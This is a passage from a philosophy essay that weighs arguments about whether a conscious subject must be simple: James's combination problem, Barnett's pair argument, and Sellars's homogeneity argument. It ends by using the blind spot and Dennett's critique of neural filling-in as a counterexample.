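The third step is the weak one. Unity may be a way of having experiences, and a way of having experiences can affect what they are like without being another experience. When two people sing in time with each other, their timing changes how the song sounds, but it is not a third voice. Tye could ask what sort of thing a way of having experiences is, and defenders of parts have not said much about that. Still, he needs a reason to think that everything that affects how an experience feels must be an experience, and without one the regress does not start. Bayne and Chalmers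 avoid a related regress by saying that a total experience *subsumes* the simpler ones, which means roughly that what it is like to have a simpler one is an aspect of what it is like to have the total. A total experience also subsumes itself, so it doesn't need a larger experience to join it to the others.

Part of this dispute may be about how to count experiences. If we count them by what they are like, who has them and when, Mary has several. A follower of James can say that these are only "slices" of one experience, but this raises the question of what unifies the slices, and most of the rival theories of unity can be restated as answers to it.

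Neither side's view implies that Mary herself is simple, and James's view even helps materialists in one respect, because if there are no small experiences in the brain, nobody has to explain how they add up. Materialists still have to explain why one large brain process should have any experience at all, and James left open the possibility that the new mental fact is an effect on a soul.

### Minds built from smaller minds

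Panpsychists believe that consciousness is a basic feature of the world and that even some particles have very simple experiences. *Constitutive* panpsychists add that a person's consciousness consists in the consciousness of the particles. This is close to the mind-stuff theory, and James's objection to it is now called the "combination problem". The objection is a bigger problem for panpsychists than for Bayne or Dainton, who can say that Mary's seeing and hearing were Mary's all along. A panpsychist's particles are subjects in their own right, like the twelve men, and must somehow give rise to a further subject. Anyone who thinks each neuron has its own experience faces the same problem, as in the philosopher David Pearce's picture of neurons as "pixels".

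James came to find his own objection unbearable. In *The Compounding of Consciousness* he applies it to the view, held by philosophers such as Josiah Royce, that all our minds are parts of one absolute mind. The absolute knows the answer to every question, while we are curious and in doubt, so it seems our experiences cannot be the same as its experiences. But James also disliked the conclusion his logic led to, a world of separate experiences that replace one another and have no being in common. He thought he had to bring back souls that do the combining, give up the logic of identity, or admit that life is irrational. He said souls would not help because they explain the compounding of sensations no better than calling a man an octogenarian explains how he has lived for eighty years. Encouraged by Henri Bergson's books, he gave up the logic of identity.

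Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, looks for a cheaper way out. He begins by separating three claims that are easy to run together:

- a conscious subject cannot have parts;
- a conscious subject cannot have parts that are themselves conscious subjects;
- the experiences of a conscious subject cannot be explained by the experiences of its parts and the relations between them.

The togetherness argument depends on the claim that a subject cannot have parts, which the example of the twelve men does not establish. At most, the example suggests that conscious beings do not combine into further conscious beings. A materialist who thinks that no neuron is conscious can accept that and still believe that people are made of parts.

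Roelofs disagrees. We ordinarily assume that an experience can belong to only one subject, but Roelofs thinks we can weaken this rule and still keep what is right about the privacy of experience. My pain is not yours, but a pain that belongs to a part of me might also be mine. That would be one pain with two owners, one of them part of the other, so there would be no hundred-and-first feeling to explain. Similarly, when a person's hand touches a table, the person touches it too, and we count this as one touch.

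Sharing alone would give the group of twelve men only twelve separate thoughts of single words. So Roelofs adds an account of unity, modelled on how we perceive partly hidden things. A person who sees a cat behind a fence sees it as continuing behind the slats. Similarly, each experience in a unified mind is supposed to have a character that points to the others it is unified with, so that Mary's hearing of the song somehow indicates the crowd. The twelve men's thoughts do not point to one another in this way, which would explain why no one grasps the sentence.

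This answer is coherent, and it removes the apparent contradiction that led James to give up logic. It is less convincing for particles. If Mary's experience consists of the experiences of her particles, it seems an electron's experience would have to point to those of a vast number of other particles, so it would no longer be very simple. Roelofs defends only the possibility that people consist of conscious parts, so he only needs the example of the twelve men not to rule it out.

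### Barnett's pair of people

Barnett starts from an even smaller group, a pair of people. If both pinch their arms at the same moment, each feels a pain, but the pair feels nothing. Barnett calls the general claim that no pair of conscious beings could itself be conscious "The Datum". It seems different from other claims about groups. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm observed that two people who each weigh 150 pounds form a pair that weighs 300 pounds, but if one wants colder weather and the other wants warmer, the pair does not want anything. Barnett's argument is an inference to the best explanation.

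1. No pair of people could itself be conscious.
2. Something explains this: there is a feature that every conscious being must have and no pair of people could have.
3. If the explanation is not the number, relations, nature or structure of the parts, or some combination of these, it is that a pair is not simple.
4. No combination of these explains it.
5. So conscious beings must be simple.

Barnett first considers rival explanations one at a time. One is that two parts are too few. But the whole population of the world seems no better a candidate, since it sounds absurd to say that everyone is in agony while the population itself is in bliss. Another is that the two people stand in the wrong relations. To test this, Barnett imagines that scientists shrink two people, train them to do the work of Paul McCartney's left and right brain hemispheres, and put them in his skull. When somebody pinches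 his arm, one of them identifies the signal and notifies the other, and McCartney's mouth says "Stop that!" Barnett allows that McCartney may even survive this, but it still seems absurd that the *pair* should feel the pinch.

The kind of part does not seem to explain why a pair of people cannot have experiences, since pairs of carrots, dogs or neurons seem no more capable of it, and we can judge this without studying neurons. Finally, the explanation does not seem to be that a pair is a mere collection, which exists whenever its members do. A clay bowl is more than a mere collection, because it would stop existing if someone scattered its atoms across the universe, while the collection of atoms would still exist. The two shrunken people also form a system that would stop existing if they left the skull, yet this system seems to Barnett no more likely to be conscious than the pair.

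A materialist will say that all four conditions have to hold at once, as they do in a brain. Barnett therefore adds them one after another, mostly with examples from Ned Block. In the first, a billion citizens of China pass signals by radio so that together they do what a brain does. In the second, billions of tiny men replace a person's neurons one by one, until they form a brain-like structure in the head. The next example uses real neurons, and Barnett takes it from Peter Unger and Arnold Zuboff. Surgeons separate a brain into single cells, miles apart, and radio transmitters keep them in contact. On Mondays the neurons are idle, and a human operates each one's transmitter instead. Barnett finds it equally absurd that a person could *be* this scattered system when humans operate the transmitters and when the neurons do.

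The remaining case is the ordinary body, with all its parts in place. Barnett asks the reader to look at McCartney through a series of magic goggles. The first pair shows the cells of his skin, a stronger pair shows atoms with wide spaces between them, and the last shows something like the night sky. Barnett thinks the idea that such a thing could taste French fries is as absurd as the idea that a galaxy could.

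Most people would nevertheless say that human bodies are conscious, and Barnett offers two explanations. First, they may mean only that a body is the body *of* a conscious being. We can imagine waking up in McCartney's body, but we cannot imagine a chair swapping bodies with another chair, which suggests that we do not think of people as identical to their bodies. Second, we usually see a body as one solid, human-shaped thing, so we easily forget that it has parts.

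### Objections to Barnett and Rickabaugh's defence

By the time Barnett introduces the goggles, nothing distinguishes his example from an ordinary human being. The body has the right number of parts, of the right kind, in the right arrangement. So premise 4 requires us to accept that an ordinary human body is not conscious, which is just what a materialist denies. The pair of people puts us in a frame of mind in which this step seems natural, but does not support it. Barnett is open about this, calling the argument a long development of an "intuition pump". But that frame of mind may be misleading, since through the same goggles it would also seem absurd that McCartney is digesting his lunch, even though he is.

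Block draws the opposite conclusion from a related case, in which tiny aliens in spaceships gradually replace the particles of our bodies. He thinks the resulting system would be conscious, because we already know that systems with brains have experiences. Barnett objects that this assumes we are composites. He is right, so a dualist will not accept Block's reasoning. But a materialist can fairly reply that anyone with other evidence that people are composites will not be persuaded by the goggles case. The obvious evidence is the close correlation between mental states and brain states. Barnett thinks it too weak, and asks us to suppose that our heads turned out to contain little men whose states matched our experiences just as closely. He doubts we would then believe that we *were* systems of little men. But if surgeons found such men in every head, and a person lost her sight whenever a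 particular team of them stopped work, the belief would be much less absurd than it is now.

Other critics accept that our intuitions need an explanation but offer a different one from Barnett's. In *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind* (2008), Barnett argues that our naive idea of a conscious being requires it to be simple. That would explain why, before firing at a giant-shaped swarm of bees marching towards us, we would consider the suffering of each bee but not of the swarm. Rory Madden, in *The Naive Topology of the Conscious Subject* (2012), replies that the idea requires only that a conscious being be *topologically integrated*, which means roughly that any part of it can be reached from any other without crossing its boundary. A pair of people fails this test, as do a swarm, a nation and a scattered brain. Even the goggles fit Madden's explanation,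 because they make a body look like a cloud of separate specks.

Conjoined twins are a harder case for Madden. Their bodies form one connected whole, yet it seems that each twin has experiences and the pair has none. Mills (2020), in *Consciousness and Topology*, argues that integration cannot explain The Datum and that Barnett's argument survives. Chomanski (2019), in *Could there be scattered subjects of consciousness?*, considers experiments on bodily illusions. In the rubber-hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a false hand in time with her own hidden one, and comes to feel that the false hand is hers. In bilocation illusions, people seem to be in two places at once. If people can take themselves to be scattered, the naive idea of a subject may not require integration, and Chomanski concludes that the results provisionally favour Barnett. All this evidence concerns how we *think*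 of conscious beings, so it could show that we think of them as simple without settling whether they are.

Rickabaugh (2025), in *Why There is No Us in Consciousness*, gives the fullest recent defence of Barnett's argument. He argues that none of the objections has defeated it, strengthens it with further claims about parts and wholes, and holds that a significant body of empirical work supports it against a recent objection. He also concludes, as Barnett did not explicitly, that the argument is plausibly a defence of an immaterial self or "bodily soul". That conclusion needs a further premise, since a simple subject might also be a physical particle. However well the rival explanations of The Datum fare, the defence still has to deal with the goggles, where the argument is no longer about pairs and we have to judge the human body directly.

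Barnett's best point against many materialists is that two ideas proposed by Hilary Putnam are inconsistent. The first is that having a mind depends on how a system's parts function together, not on what they are made of. The second, which Putnam stipulated to exclude swarms of bees, is that nothing with parts capable of feeling pain can itself feel pain. By the second idea, a system of people is not conscious, however it is organised. If the people were replaced with neurons that function in the same way, then by the first idea nothing relevant would change, so the system of neurons would not be conscious either. Since this works for every organisation, no system could be conscious. The reasoning is valid, but it does not show which idea to give up. A materialist could say that the material of the parts does matter, or that a suitably organised swarm would feel pain. Eric Schwitzgebel, in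 *The Weirdness of the World*, argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Barnett would treat that as a reason to reject materialism, but a materialist might instead doubt our intuitions about groups.

### Hasker's version and Bayne's alternative

The twelve men illustrate the principle behind William Hasker's argument about Mary's view of the street, though his argument does not need groups of people. The principle is that nobody sees a whole scene just because different parts of her are aware of different pieces of it. Most materialists can accept this, because they think the whole brain sees the street and do not think a neuron is aware of anything.

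Hasker may be right that a whole does nothing beyond the coordinated working of its parts, but the parts need not do the same kind of thing as the whole. A clock keeps time, for example, although none of its wheels does. So even if seeing the street is something the neurons do together, it need not be made up of many small acts of seeing. Hasker would have to show that awareness cannot arise from the activity of things that are not aware. Whether it can is a serious question, but it is the general question of how consciousness could be physical, and it would arise even for a creature that only ever had one simple sensation. The unity of Mary's experiences would then add nothing to the case against materialism.

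Bayne rejects unity arguments for dualism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the unity of Mary's experiences consists in their being parts of one total experience, while the subject who has them is an animal. He thinks it is a *biological* necessity that all of an animal's experiences are unified, part of how the organism is meant to work. If he is right, the unity of an experience does not directly show that the subject who has it is simple. A dualist can fairly reply that Bayne has said what unity is without explaining how billions of cells produce it. But not knowing how cells produce unity does not establish the dualist's claim that they can't.

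### Does a badly connected group tell us anything about a brain?

James and Barnett both begin with a group of people that has no mind of its own. We can learn about brains from such a group only if we know that it resembles a brain in whatever respect matters for consciousness.

James varies only how close together his twelve men stand. They exchange no signals, so the example cannot show what exchanging signals would do. But a materialist has to say more than that the men lack connections. If each man called out his word, the result would probably be twelve men who each know the sentence, and still no further mind that knows it. Conversation gives every listener a copy of the message but leaves each brain working separately. The connections inside a brain are much more extensive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the main bridge between its two halves at about 200 million neurons,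 and the cells on either side constantly change what the others are doing. Nobody has observed a group of people connected like that.

James himself had evidence that such connections matter. He argued that if feelings joined directly with other feelings, a cut through the brain should make no difference to consciousness, since it would cut only nerves. But damage that separates a person's centre for hearing or sight from the rest of the cortex also separates the words he hears or reads from all his other ideas. James used this against the mind-stuff theory, but it is also a reason to think that whether experiences occur together depends on how the parts of the brain are connected. James's twelve men lack these connections, so groups like them are a poor guide to what a brain can do. The evidence does not prove that the brain is the subject, since a soul's unity might also depend on the brain.

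Barnett tries to close this gap by stipulating that his imaginary citizens or tiny men are connected as neurons are. But we can then be much less sure that they share no mind. We have good reason to deny that twelve real, badly connected men share one, since nothing they do together requires a shared mind to explain it. If a nation ran a human body, however, that body would complain of headaches and describe the view from its window. We would have the same outward evidence of a mind that we have for other people, and our only reason to deny it would be the feeling that the idea is absurd.

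The view that connections make the difference still faces a difficulty. Suppose surgeons could join two people's brains one fibre at a time. They would start with two subjects, and if enough fibres could make them one, it seems that some particular fibre must have done it, which is hard to believe. Barnett's answer is that no number of fibres would ever turn the pair into a subject. But Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, deny that there must always be a definite whole number of subjects, and if they are right there need be no decisive fibre. Experience halfway through the operation is hard to imagine, but Susan Hurley, whom Bayne and Chalmers quote, says there is nothing it is like to be partly unified, so we should not expect to be able to imagine it.

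## Sellars's pink ice cube: uniform colour and a brain made of cells

The seamlessness argument relies only on a single even colour, so groups of people have no bearing on it. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) gave the argument its best-known form in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), with the example of a pink ice cube.

Sellars contrasts two pictures of the world. The *manifest image* contains people and solid, coloured things, much as they appear to us. The *scientific image* explains what we observe by postulating things we cannot observe, such as particles. He wanted to combine the two, and colour was one of the hardest things to fit in.

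### From the cube to the brain

A ladder consists of pieces of wood, none of which is a ladder. Sellars sees nothing puzzling in this, because being a ladder is just having pieces with certain shapes, joined in certain ways. He thinks being pink is different. The cube looks pink through and through, so that every region, however small, is pink. Sellars calls this "ultimate homogeneity". It does not require a single shade, since a cube with red and white swirls also has it if every region has some colour.

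Sellars's argument relies on the principle that if a thing is strictly a system of objects, each of its properties must consist in the properties of those objects and the relations among them.

1. The cube we see is pink in every region, however small.
2. According to physics, an ice cube is a system of particles, and the particles have no colour.
3. By the principle, any colour the system has must consist in the properties and relations of colourless particles.
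4. No arrangement of colourless particles amounts to something that is pink in every region.
5. So the cube we see is not strictly a system of particles.

Sellars concludes that the pink cube is the way a system of particles appears to us. He thus moves the pink from the cube to the perceiver's sensation, as Descartes and others had done when physicists first stopped mentioning colours in their explanations. In the second half of the argument, he asks whether the sensation could be a state of the brain.

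1. A sensation of pink has a feature that corresponds to the pink of the cube, including its homogeneity.
2. The brain, as physiologists describe it, is a system of neurons. A group of neurons divides into smaller groups, but the division ends at single neurons, and the state of a single neuron is not the state of a group.
3. By the principle, no state of such a system could be homogeneous in the way that the sensation is.
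4. So the sensation is not a state of the brain as physiologists describe it.

Sellars says he is not defending the principle, although it needs a defence. It is less strict than Clarke's rule about sums. Collins's clock is not a counterexample, because the principle allows for the relations among the wheels as well as their properties. Someone who thinks complex systems can have entirely new basic qualities will reject the principle, but many materialists would accept it.

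Sellars adds a general principle about systems to the basic seamlessness argument, and uses it to explain why a state of many cells could not be smooth. He also concludes that science must accommodate something homogeneous.

In another respect Sellars claims less than earlier critics of materialism. He believes that thoughts may well be brain processes, because we conceive of a thought by the role it plays. Someone who follows a chess match by telegraph can know that White has castled without knowing what the pieces look like or are made of. Likewise, we can know the role of a thought without knowing what plays it, and neurons could play it. But we conceive of a sensation of pink by its quality, which we model on the pink of a surface, and Sellars finds nothing like that quality in the activity of neurons.

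### Sensations as basic items in a future science

Sellars disliked the two obvious options, which were to add homogeneous "sense fields" to the particles of the brain or to say that homogeneity is an appearance that exists nowhere in space and time. He hoped that a later physics would offer a third. Perhaps particles are special points in something continuous and more basic. Physicists who study lifeless matter could treat this continuous thing as a collection of particles without losing anything. Sensory qualities could then be a further dimension of natural processes, one that occurs only in systems as complex as a nervous system.

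He developed this idea in his Carus Lectures, which he gave in 1977 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars*. There he proposed that everything consists of "absolute processes", which are not changes in some underlying thing. Sensings of pink are among them. *Sellars' Argument for an Ontology of Absolute Processes* (Landy, 2019) explains that these sensings and the processes that appear to us as neurons affect each other. Sellars insisted on this interaction because he thought that dualism and its rivals added colour to an already complete physical world, in which it had no causal role.

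His solution has serious problems. If sensings make a difference to neurons, the physics of lifeless matter should give wrong predictions somewhere inside the brain, and nobody has found such a failure. If they make no difference, Sellars's objection to his rivals applies to him too. Calling sensings basic also doesn't explain why they accompany only some neural activity. Lockwood also doubts that a grainy source could produce a perfectly smooth quality, since no field known to science behaves like that. It would be reasonable to accept these problems only if sensations really were homogeneous.

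### Red and white stripes that look pink

Suppose a tablet displays a square whose columns of pixels alternate between red and white. Whether a viewer sees stripes depends on how many pixels fit into one degree of her field of view, about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured how fine a pattern people can detect by sliding a screen towards and away from 18 observers. For black-and-white patterns in the centre of vision, the average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and the best observers reached about 120. For red-green patterns, the average was 89.

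Ashraf and colleagues give the resolution of a 13-inch iPad Pro as 65 pixels per degree at a distance of 35 centimetres. That makes each pixel about a tenth of a millimetre wide, and at this distance a viewer with average eyesight should be able to make out the stripes. At 70 centimetres, one degree covers twice the width of screen, or about 130 pixels, which is more than any of the observers could resolve. The red and white light now blend in the viewer's eye, and the square looks evenly pink, though the screen has not changed and the square contains no pink pixels.

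A detector that cannot pick up a thing's grain will register the thing as uniform, so a reading of uniformity is weak evidence that the thing has uniform parts. Sellars could accept this, because he already denies that the physical cube is pink through and through. The example counts against his argument only if something similar is true of the sensation. A materialist can say that it is, by distinguishing a representation's content from its vehicle. Scattered cells can represent the whole square as pink. Daniel Dennett compares this to a colouring book, in which the number in a region can stand for pink all over that region.

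The example also casts doubt on the claim that the cube *looks* pink in every region, "however small". The philosopher C. A. Hooker, whom Landy quotes, thinks that people slide from "I do not experience this colour as complex" to "I experience it as not complex". From 70 centimetres the viewer does not see any stripes, but her experience may leave open whether there are any. In *Low Res Consciousness*, Yetter Chappell discusses a similar case, in which a reader experiences a word at the edge of vision as text but not as any particular word. The pink square may be like this, though most people would probably say that they experience it as smooth.

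David Rosenthal has offered a better argument for Sellars's claim that colour is homogeneous. To pick out a part of a pink patch, we have to see or imagine a boundary around that part. A visible boundary requires a contrast of colours, and an imaginary one has colour on both sides, so every part we can pick out has a colour. Rosenthal accepts that we are therefore aware of colours as homogeneous. But he points out that a coloured surface also has parts too small to see, and the argument does not apply to them. He thinks a sensation can likewise appear homogeneous while being a neural state that isn't.

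Landy tries to close this gap with an idea from Kant. With sharper senses we could perceive the tiny parts too, and we could represent them only as having some quality that fills their space. But that quality need not be a colour, since it could be resistance to pressure. The argument also shows at most how we must *represent* things. To conclude that sensations are homogeneous, we would also have to accept much of Kant's idealism, which few materialists will do.

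### Lockwood's grain problem

Lockwood accepts that limited resolution explains why screens and pictures can look uniform. His example is a newspaper photograph, which consists of black dots but looks from a distance like continuous patches of grey. He denies that introspection works the same way. A person sees the photograph by forming a mental representation of it, and detail can be lost between the paper and the representation. But if an experience is a brain state and the person is directly aware of it, there is no intermediate stage at which the grain could disappear, because a mind cannot view itself from a distance. Lockwood says that adding an inner representation of the experience only raises the same problem for that representation.

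The regress arises only if the viewer must be directly aware of each representation as it really is, and a materialist can reject that assumption. Her judgement that her experience is evenly pink is another brain state, and it may carry almost no information about the cells that she sees with. The judgement is made of parts too, but nobody has to inspect it, and it need not be smooth to be *about* something smooth.

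Lockwood wants to keep direct awareness because of an idea he takes from Bertrand Russell. Physics, on this view, tells us how matter is structured but not what it is like in itself, and only in our own experience do we meet a piece of matter from within. That raises two further difficulties, which he also counts as aspects of the grain problem. One is that the layout of experience does not seem to match the three-dimensional layout of brain activity, even roughly. The other is variety. Neurons that deal with sound are much like neurons that deal with light, yet hearing a note is nothing like seeing a flash. Lockwood compares this to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint. Both difficulties would remain if our experiences were visibly grainy, so they do not support the argument from seamlessness. (The name can also cause confusion, because *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism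 and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) uses "grain problem" for the question of which scale of description matters for consciousness.)

Lockwood uses quantum mechanics to explain the missing grain. A physicist can describe a quantum system using different sets of measurable quantities, called *observables*, and in the theory the set that describes the finest details is no more fundamental than the others. Lockwood suggests that a conscious subject is directly aware of part of her brain, but only through one set of observables, while a physiologist studies it through another. Similarly, a block of wood shows rings when cut one way and wavy lines when cut another.

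Lockwood offers this only as a hint towards a solution. He admits that we don't know which observables are involved, and doesn't explain why a brain should favour any of them. But his proposal already implies that a person can be directly aware of a brain state without being aware of the cells. If so, the apparent evenness of pink is no evidence that the brain contains anything even.

### Does an appearance of evenness need something even?

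Sellars has a strong reply. Resolution and representation may explain why the square seems evenly pink when it is not, but we also need to explain how it can seem pink at all. We have already moved the pink from the cube to the sensation. If we now remove it from the sensation too, he argues, we can no longer understand how anything could even appear coloured.

Landy traces this rejoinder to the difference between thinking and seeing. Someone who is told that there is a pink ice cube in the freezer may have exactly the same thought as someone who opens the door and looks. But for the person who looks, the pink is "somehow" present, as Sellars puts it. A materialist who says that apparent evenness is only a judgement that something is even seems to treat seeing as thinking.

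The rejoinder is right that seeing differs from thinking, and the pixel account does not explain the difference. A camera with the same resolution as the viewer's eye would also record an even pink, presumably without experiencing anything. This leaves unexplained why seeing feels like anything at all, but that would be just as puzzling if the cube looked speckled. To support the seamlessness argument, Sellars would have to show that whatever seeing has and thinking lacks must itself be free of grain.

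Other accounts of the difference do not require this. In his reply to the Carus Lectures, Dennett suggested that seeing and merely believing differ in how the state came about. Rosenthal (2025) proposes in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* that we can describe the qualities of sensations by their relations to one another. A sensation of orange, for example, is more like sensations of red and of yellow than those are like each other. Neural states could stand in such relations however many cells they involved. A critic may object that relations leave out what orange is like. That objection is serious, but it has nothing to do with whether orange is smooth.

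A materialist may also have to accept that introspection can mislead us. Adams (2013) describes a hypothesis of the philosopher Derk Pereboom, that introspection may represent our experiences as having qualities they lack. Pereboom grants that this conflicts with the widely shared intuition that somebody who seems to be experiencing pink could hardly be wrong about what that experience is like. But a materialist needs only a small part of the hypothesis to answer the seamlessness argument. She can trust her introspective judgment that she is experiencing an even pink, as long as she does not also rely on introspection to judge whether the state that presents the pink has parts.

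## The blind spot as a counterexample

A materialist could challenge premise 3 of the seamlessness argument by pointing to an experience that seems unbroken although its physical basis has a gap. The blind spot appears to provide one. Each eye has a patch that detects no light, yet a person who looks at a white wall with one eye closed sees no hole in it. Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, used this and similar cases to attack the idea that a smooth appearance needs something smooth underlying it.

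### How to find the gap

In the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back of the eye, the nerve fibres lie in front of the receptors whose signals they carry, so they have to pass back through the sheet to reach the brain. They all pass through at the optic disc, which has no receptors. The French scientist Edme Mariotte discovered the resulting blind spot in the 1660s, when people expected that part of the eye to be especially sensitive.

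The disc is on the nose side of each retina. Because the lens reverses the image, the part of the scene that falls on the disc is on the temple side, to the right of the right eye's line of sight and to the left of the left eye's. In *Did you see it?*, Ling, Silson and colleagues (2021) describe the blind spot as an upright oval roughly 6 degrees wide and 7 high, centred about 16 degrees from the line of sight and slightly below it. The review *A new taxonomy for perceptual filling-in* gives 15 degrees for the position and 5 for the width. People's eyes differ, but a typical blind spot is wide enough to hide about ten full moons in a row.

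Anyone can find the blind spot by drawing a small cross on a sheet of paper and a solid dot, half a centimetre wide, 8 cm to its right. The viewer closes the left eye, holds the sheet about 30 cm from the face, and keeps looking at the cross with the right eye, which puts the dot about 15 degrees from the line of sight. As the sheet moves slowly back and forth, the dot should disappear for most people somewhere between 25 and 33 cm. The viewer then sees blank paper in its place, not a dark patch, although the eye sends the brain no signal from a region of the sheet about 3 cm wide. A straight line that crosses the region also looks complete, as Scientific American's *Mind the Gap* describes.

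With both eyes open, this is easy to explain, because the two blind spots don't overlap. They are about 30 degrees apart, one on each side of the line of sight, so the dot that the right eye misses falls on a part of the left retina that has receptors.

That explanation fails because the paper still looks whole with one eye closed. Crawford (2004) reports in *Is What You See What You Get?* that the physicist David Brewster took this in 1832 as proof that God exists. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran has asked why a divine craftsman would have made the blind spot in the first place.

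People do not see a hole at the blind spot partly because a hole has an edge, and Dennett (1993) points out in *Living on the Edge* that nobody can perceive an edge without representing both sides of it. A black spot on paper looks black because receptors respond less to it than to the white around it. The optic disc has no receptors, so it sends no signal, not even one for darkness, and there is no second side for an edge. For the same reason, people do not see blackness behind their own heads.

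This explains why the viewer sees no hole, but not why she sees paper. Pessoa, Thompson and Noë (1998), in *Finding out about filling-in*, warn that researchers use "filling-in" both for what a person sees and for what the brain does. Nobody disputes that the viewer sees paper where the dot is, but researchers disagree about *neural* filling-in, the hypothesis that her brain actively produces the missing information.

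### Dennett's case against neural filling-in

Dennett begins with a passage by the philosopher C. L. Hardin, who writes that if the area around the blind spot is blue, the brain fills in blue. But Hardin says only that we notice no break in the pattern when the area is plaid. Dennett thinks this change of wording is revealing. To fill in plaid, the brain would have to line up every stripe across the gap and match every shade, which seems like a great deal of work. Yet people are just as unaware of the gap on plaid as on blue, so whatever makes them unaware of it must be available in both cases. If the brain can handle plaid without filling in the pattern, it doesn't need to fill in the blue either.

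People who speak of filling in often seem to imagine an inner equivalent of paint, which Dennett mockingly calls "figment". To show what they could mean instead, he compares three ways of recording the colours of a parrot.

- A photographic slide uses dye, so that a green patch of film represents a green patch of parrot.
- A bitmap divides the picture into tiny points and stores a number for the colour of each one.
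- A colour-by-numbers drawing stores the outline of each region and a single number for the whole of it.

A plain green square of 1,000 by 1,000 points takes a million entries in a bitmap, but only an outline and one number in the colour-by-numbers system. Both represent the whole square as green, though neither contains anything green. If no information arrives about a patch in the middle of the square, the bitmap has thousands of empty entries that must be filled to complete the picture. The colour-by-numbers drawing is already complete, because the patch lies inside a region that has its number. Dennett suggests that the brain deals with the blind spot in the colour-by-numbers way.

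Dennett's main illustration, which also appears in his book *Consciousness Explained* (1991), is a room whose wallpaper repeats one portrait of Marilyn Monroe hundreds of times. Sharp vision covers only about 2 degrees, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length. A person who walks in sees that the portraits cover the wall before she has looked directly at more than one or two of them. Away from the centre of vision, her eye cannot distinguish Marilyn from a Marilyn-shaped blob, yet the wall does not look to her like one sharp portrait surrounded by blobs. Dennett thinks it practically certain that her brain does not copy the sharp portrait hundreds of times. In his account, it identifies one Marilyn, gets no evidence that the others are different, and labels the whole area "more Marilyns". It therefore represents the fact that there are hundreds of portraits without representing each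 one separately.

The wallpaper is a thought experiment, and Dennett relies on readers to agree about how the wall would look, but some don't. In the comments under a 2004 blog post, *"Filling in" for Presentation*, one reader insisted that he would see a few clear portraits and many foggy ones, and would only infer that the foggy ones were Marilyns too. Perhaps he was describing what people find when they examine their peripheral vision carefully, and Dennett was describing what they assume when they don't. The blind spot is better evidence, because the disappearing dot shows that information is missing, and almost everyone agrees that no hole appears.

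Dennett also explains why the gap goes unnoticed. The brain has never received signals from the optic disc, so it has never developed a process that depends on them, and nothing in it registers a failure when none come. He compares this with anosognosia, in which patients with brain damage are unaware of a disability. In their case, though, he thinks the damage has destroyed existing processes that would have detected the loss.

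Dennett's argument depends on the difference between not representing something and representing its absence. A library catalogue may have no card for a book, or it may have a card marked "lost". Only the second catalogue records that a book is missing, and a librarian reading the first would find nothing wrong. He thinks that believers in neural filling-in overlook this difference. They see that the brain does not represent a hole and conclude that it must represent something in the hole's place.

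Pessoa and colleagues note that this account combines two proposals. Dennett sometimes says that the brain *ignores* the blind region, so that nothing in the brain represents it, and at other times that the brain *labels* a larger region that includes it. Ignoring the region would explain only why the viewer sees no hole. A label such as "white paper throughout" would also explain why she sees the paper continue across the 3 cm gap. The labelling proposal is therefore better, though it means that the brain does in a way represent the blind region, as part of a larger one.

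Neither proposal shows that neural filling-in does not happen. Dennett argues that there is no point in providing a detailed picture if nobody will look at it, which he calls the Thrifty Producer Principle. He is surely right that there is no inner viewer, but other brain processes might still use a point-by-point representation, for example to guide a hand or detect a movement. Dennett accepts that only experiments can settle whether the brain uses a single label or something like a bitmap. Ramachandran and the philosopher Patricia Churchland have argued that the brain does fill in the gap, and Ling and colleagues say that the evidence now favours an active process over a failure to notice the gap.

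### The premise that the example removes

We can turn Dennett's example into an objection to the seamlessness argument, though he was not writing about that argument. Suppose a woman looks at a large sheet of pink paper with one eye.

1. The sheet looks unbroken to her.
2. Her eye sends no signal from a region 5 or 6 degrees wide in the middle of the pink.
3. Her brain can represent the whole sheet as pink by applying one label to it, and it need not contain an unbroken array of signals, one for each point.
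4. So an experience can present something as unbroken even though the state that carries it is not unbroken in the same way.

If this is right, we can no longer rely on premise 3 of the seamlessness argument, that an experience identical with a brain state would have the same grain as that state. A sentence can describe the moon's orbit as continuous even though the sentence is made of separate words. As Dennett puts it, "You don't need a continuous representation to represent motion as continuous".

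Blending in the eye can't explain what we see at the blind spot, because the eye receives nothing from that region to blend. In the example of the striped screen, by contrast, one could say that the eye blends the stripes and passes on an even pink.

The explanation of why the blind spot goes unnoticed also applies to the spaces between the brain's billions of cells. No process in the brain depends on input from the space between two neighbouring neurons, just as none depends on input from the optic disc. So nothing in the brain would register those spaces as missing input, and we should not expect a person to notice them.

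Step 3 of the objection can be challenged, because Ramachandran and Churchland may be right that the brain produces signals for the missing region. Some later stage may then have no gap, and the viewer's experience could be identical with activity at that stage. If so, the blind spot is not an example of an unbroken appearance with a broken carrier. But this would do little to help the defender of the seamlessness argument, because the later stage also consists of separate cells. Even without a hole 6 degrees wide, it would still have the grain that premise 2 ascribes to every brain state.

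People who believe in neural filling-in can reject premise 3 too. Pessoa and colleagues use the term *analytic isomorphism* for the doctrine that an explanation of what a person sees must find a final stage in the brain whose activity matches it. On this view, seeing an even expanse requires evenly spread activity. The idea has a long history in vision science. In 1865 the physicist Ernst Mach proposed that every detail of a mental event has a corresponding physical detail. In 1978 Floyd Ratliff and Lawrence Sirovich argued that people misread Mach if they demand a physical process with the same *form* as the appearance. Pessoa and colleagues think Dennett is wrong to deny that neural filling-in occurs. But premise 3 needs a guarantee that brain activity matches what the person sees, and they agree with Dennett that there is no such guarantee and that only experiments can show whether the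 two match in a given case.

### Is the gap in the experience or only in the input?

A defender of the argument can answer that the gap is only in what the eye sends to the brain, and that the woman's experience of the pink sheet has no gap. The defender may add that the example supports the argument, because the experience is unbroken while the bodily process behind it is not, so the two are different things.

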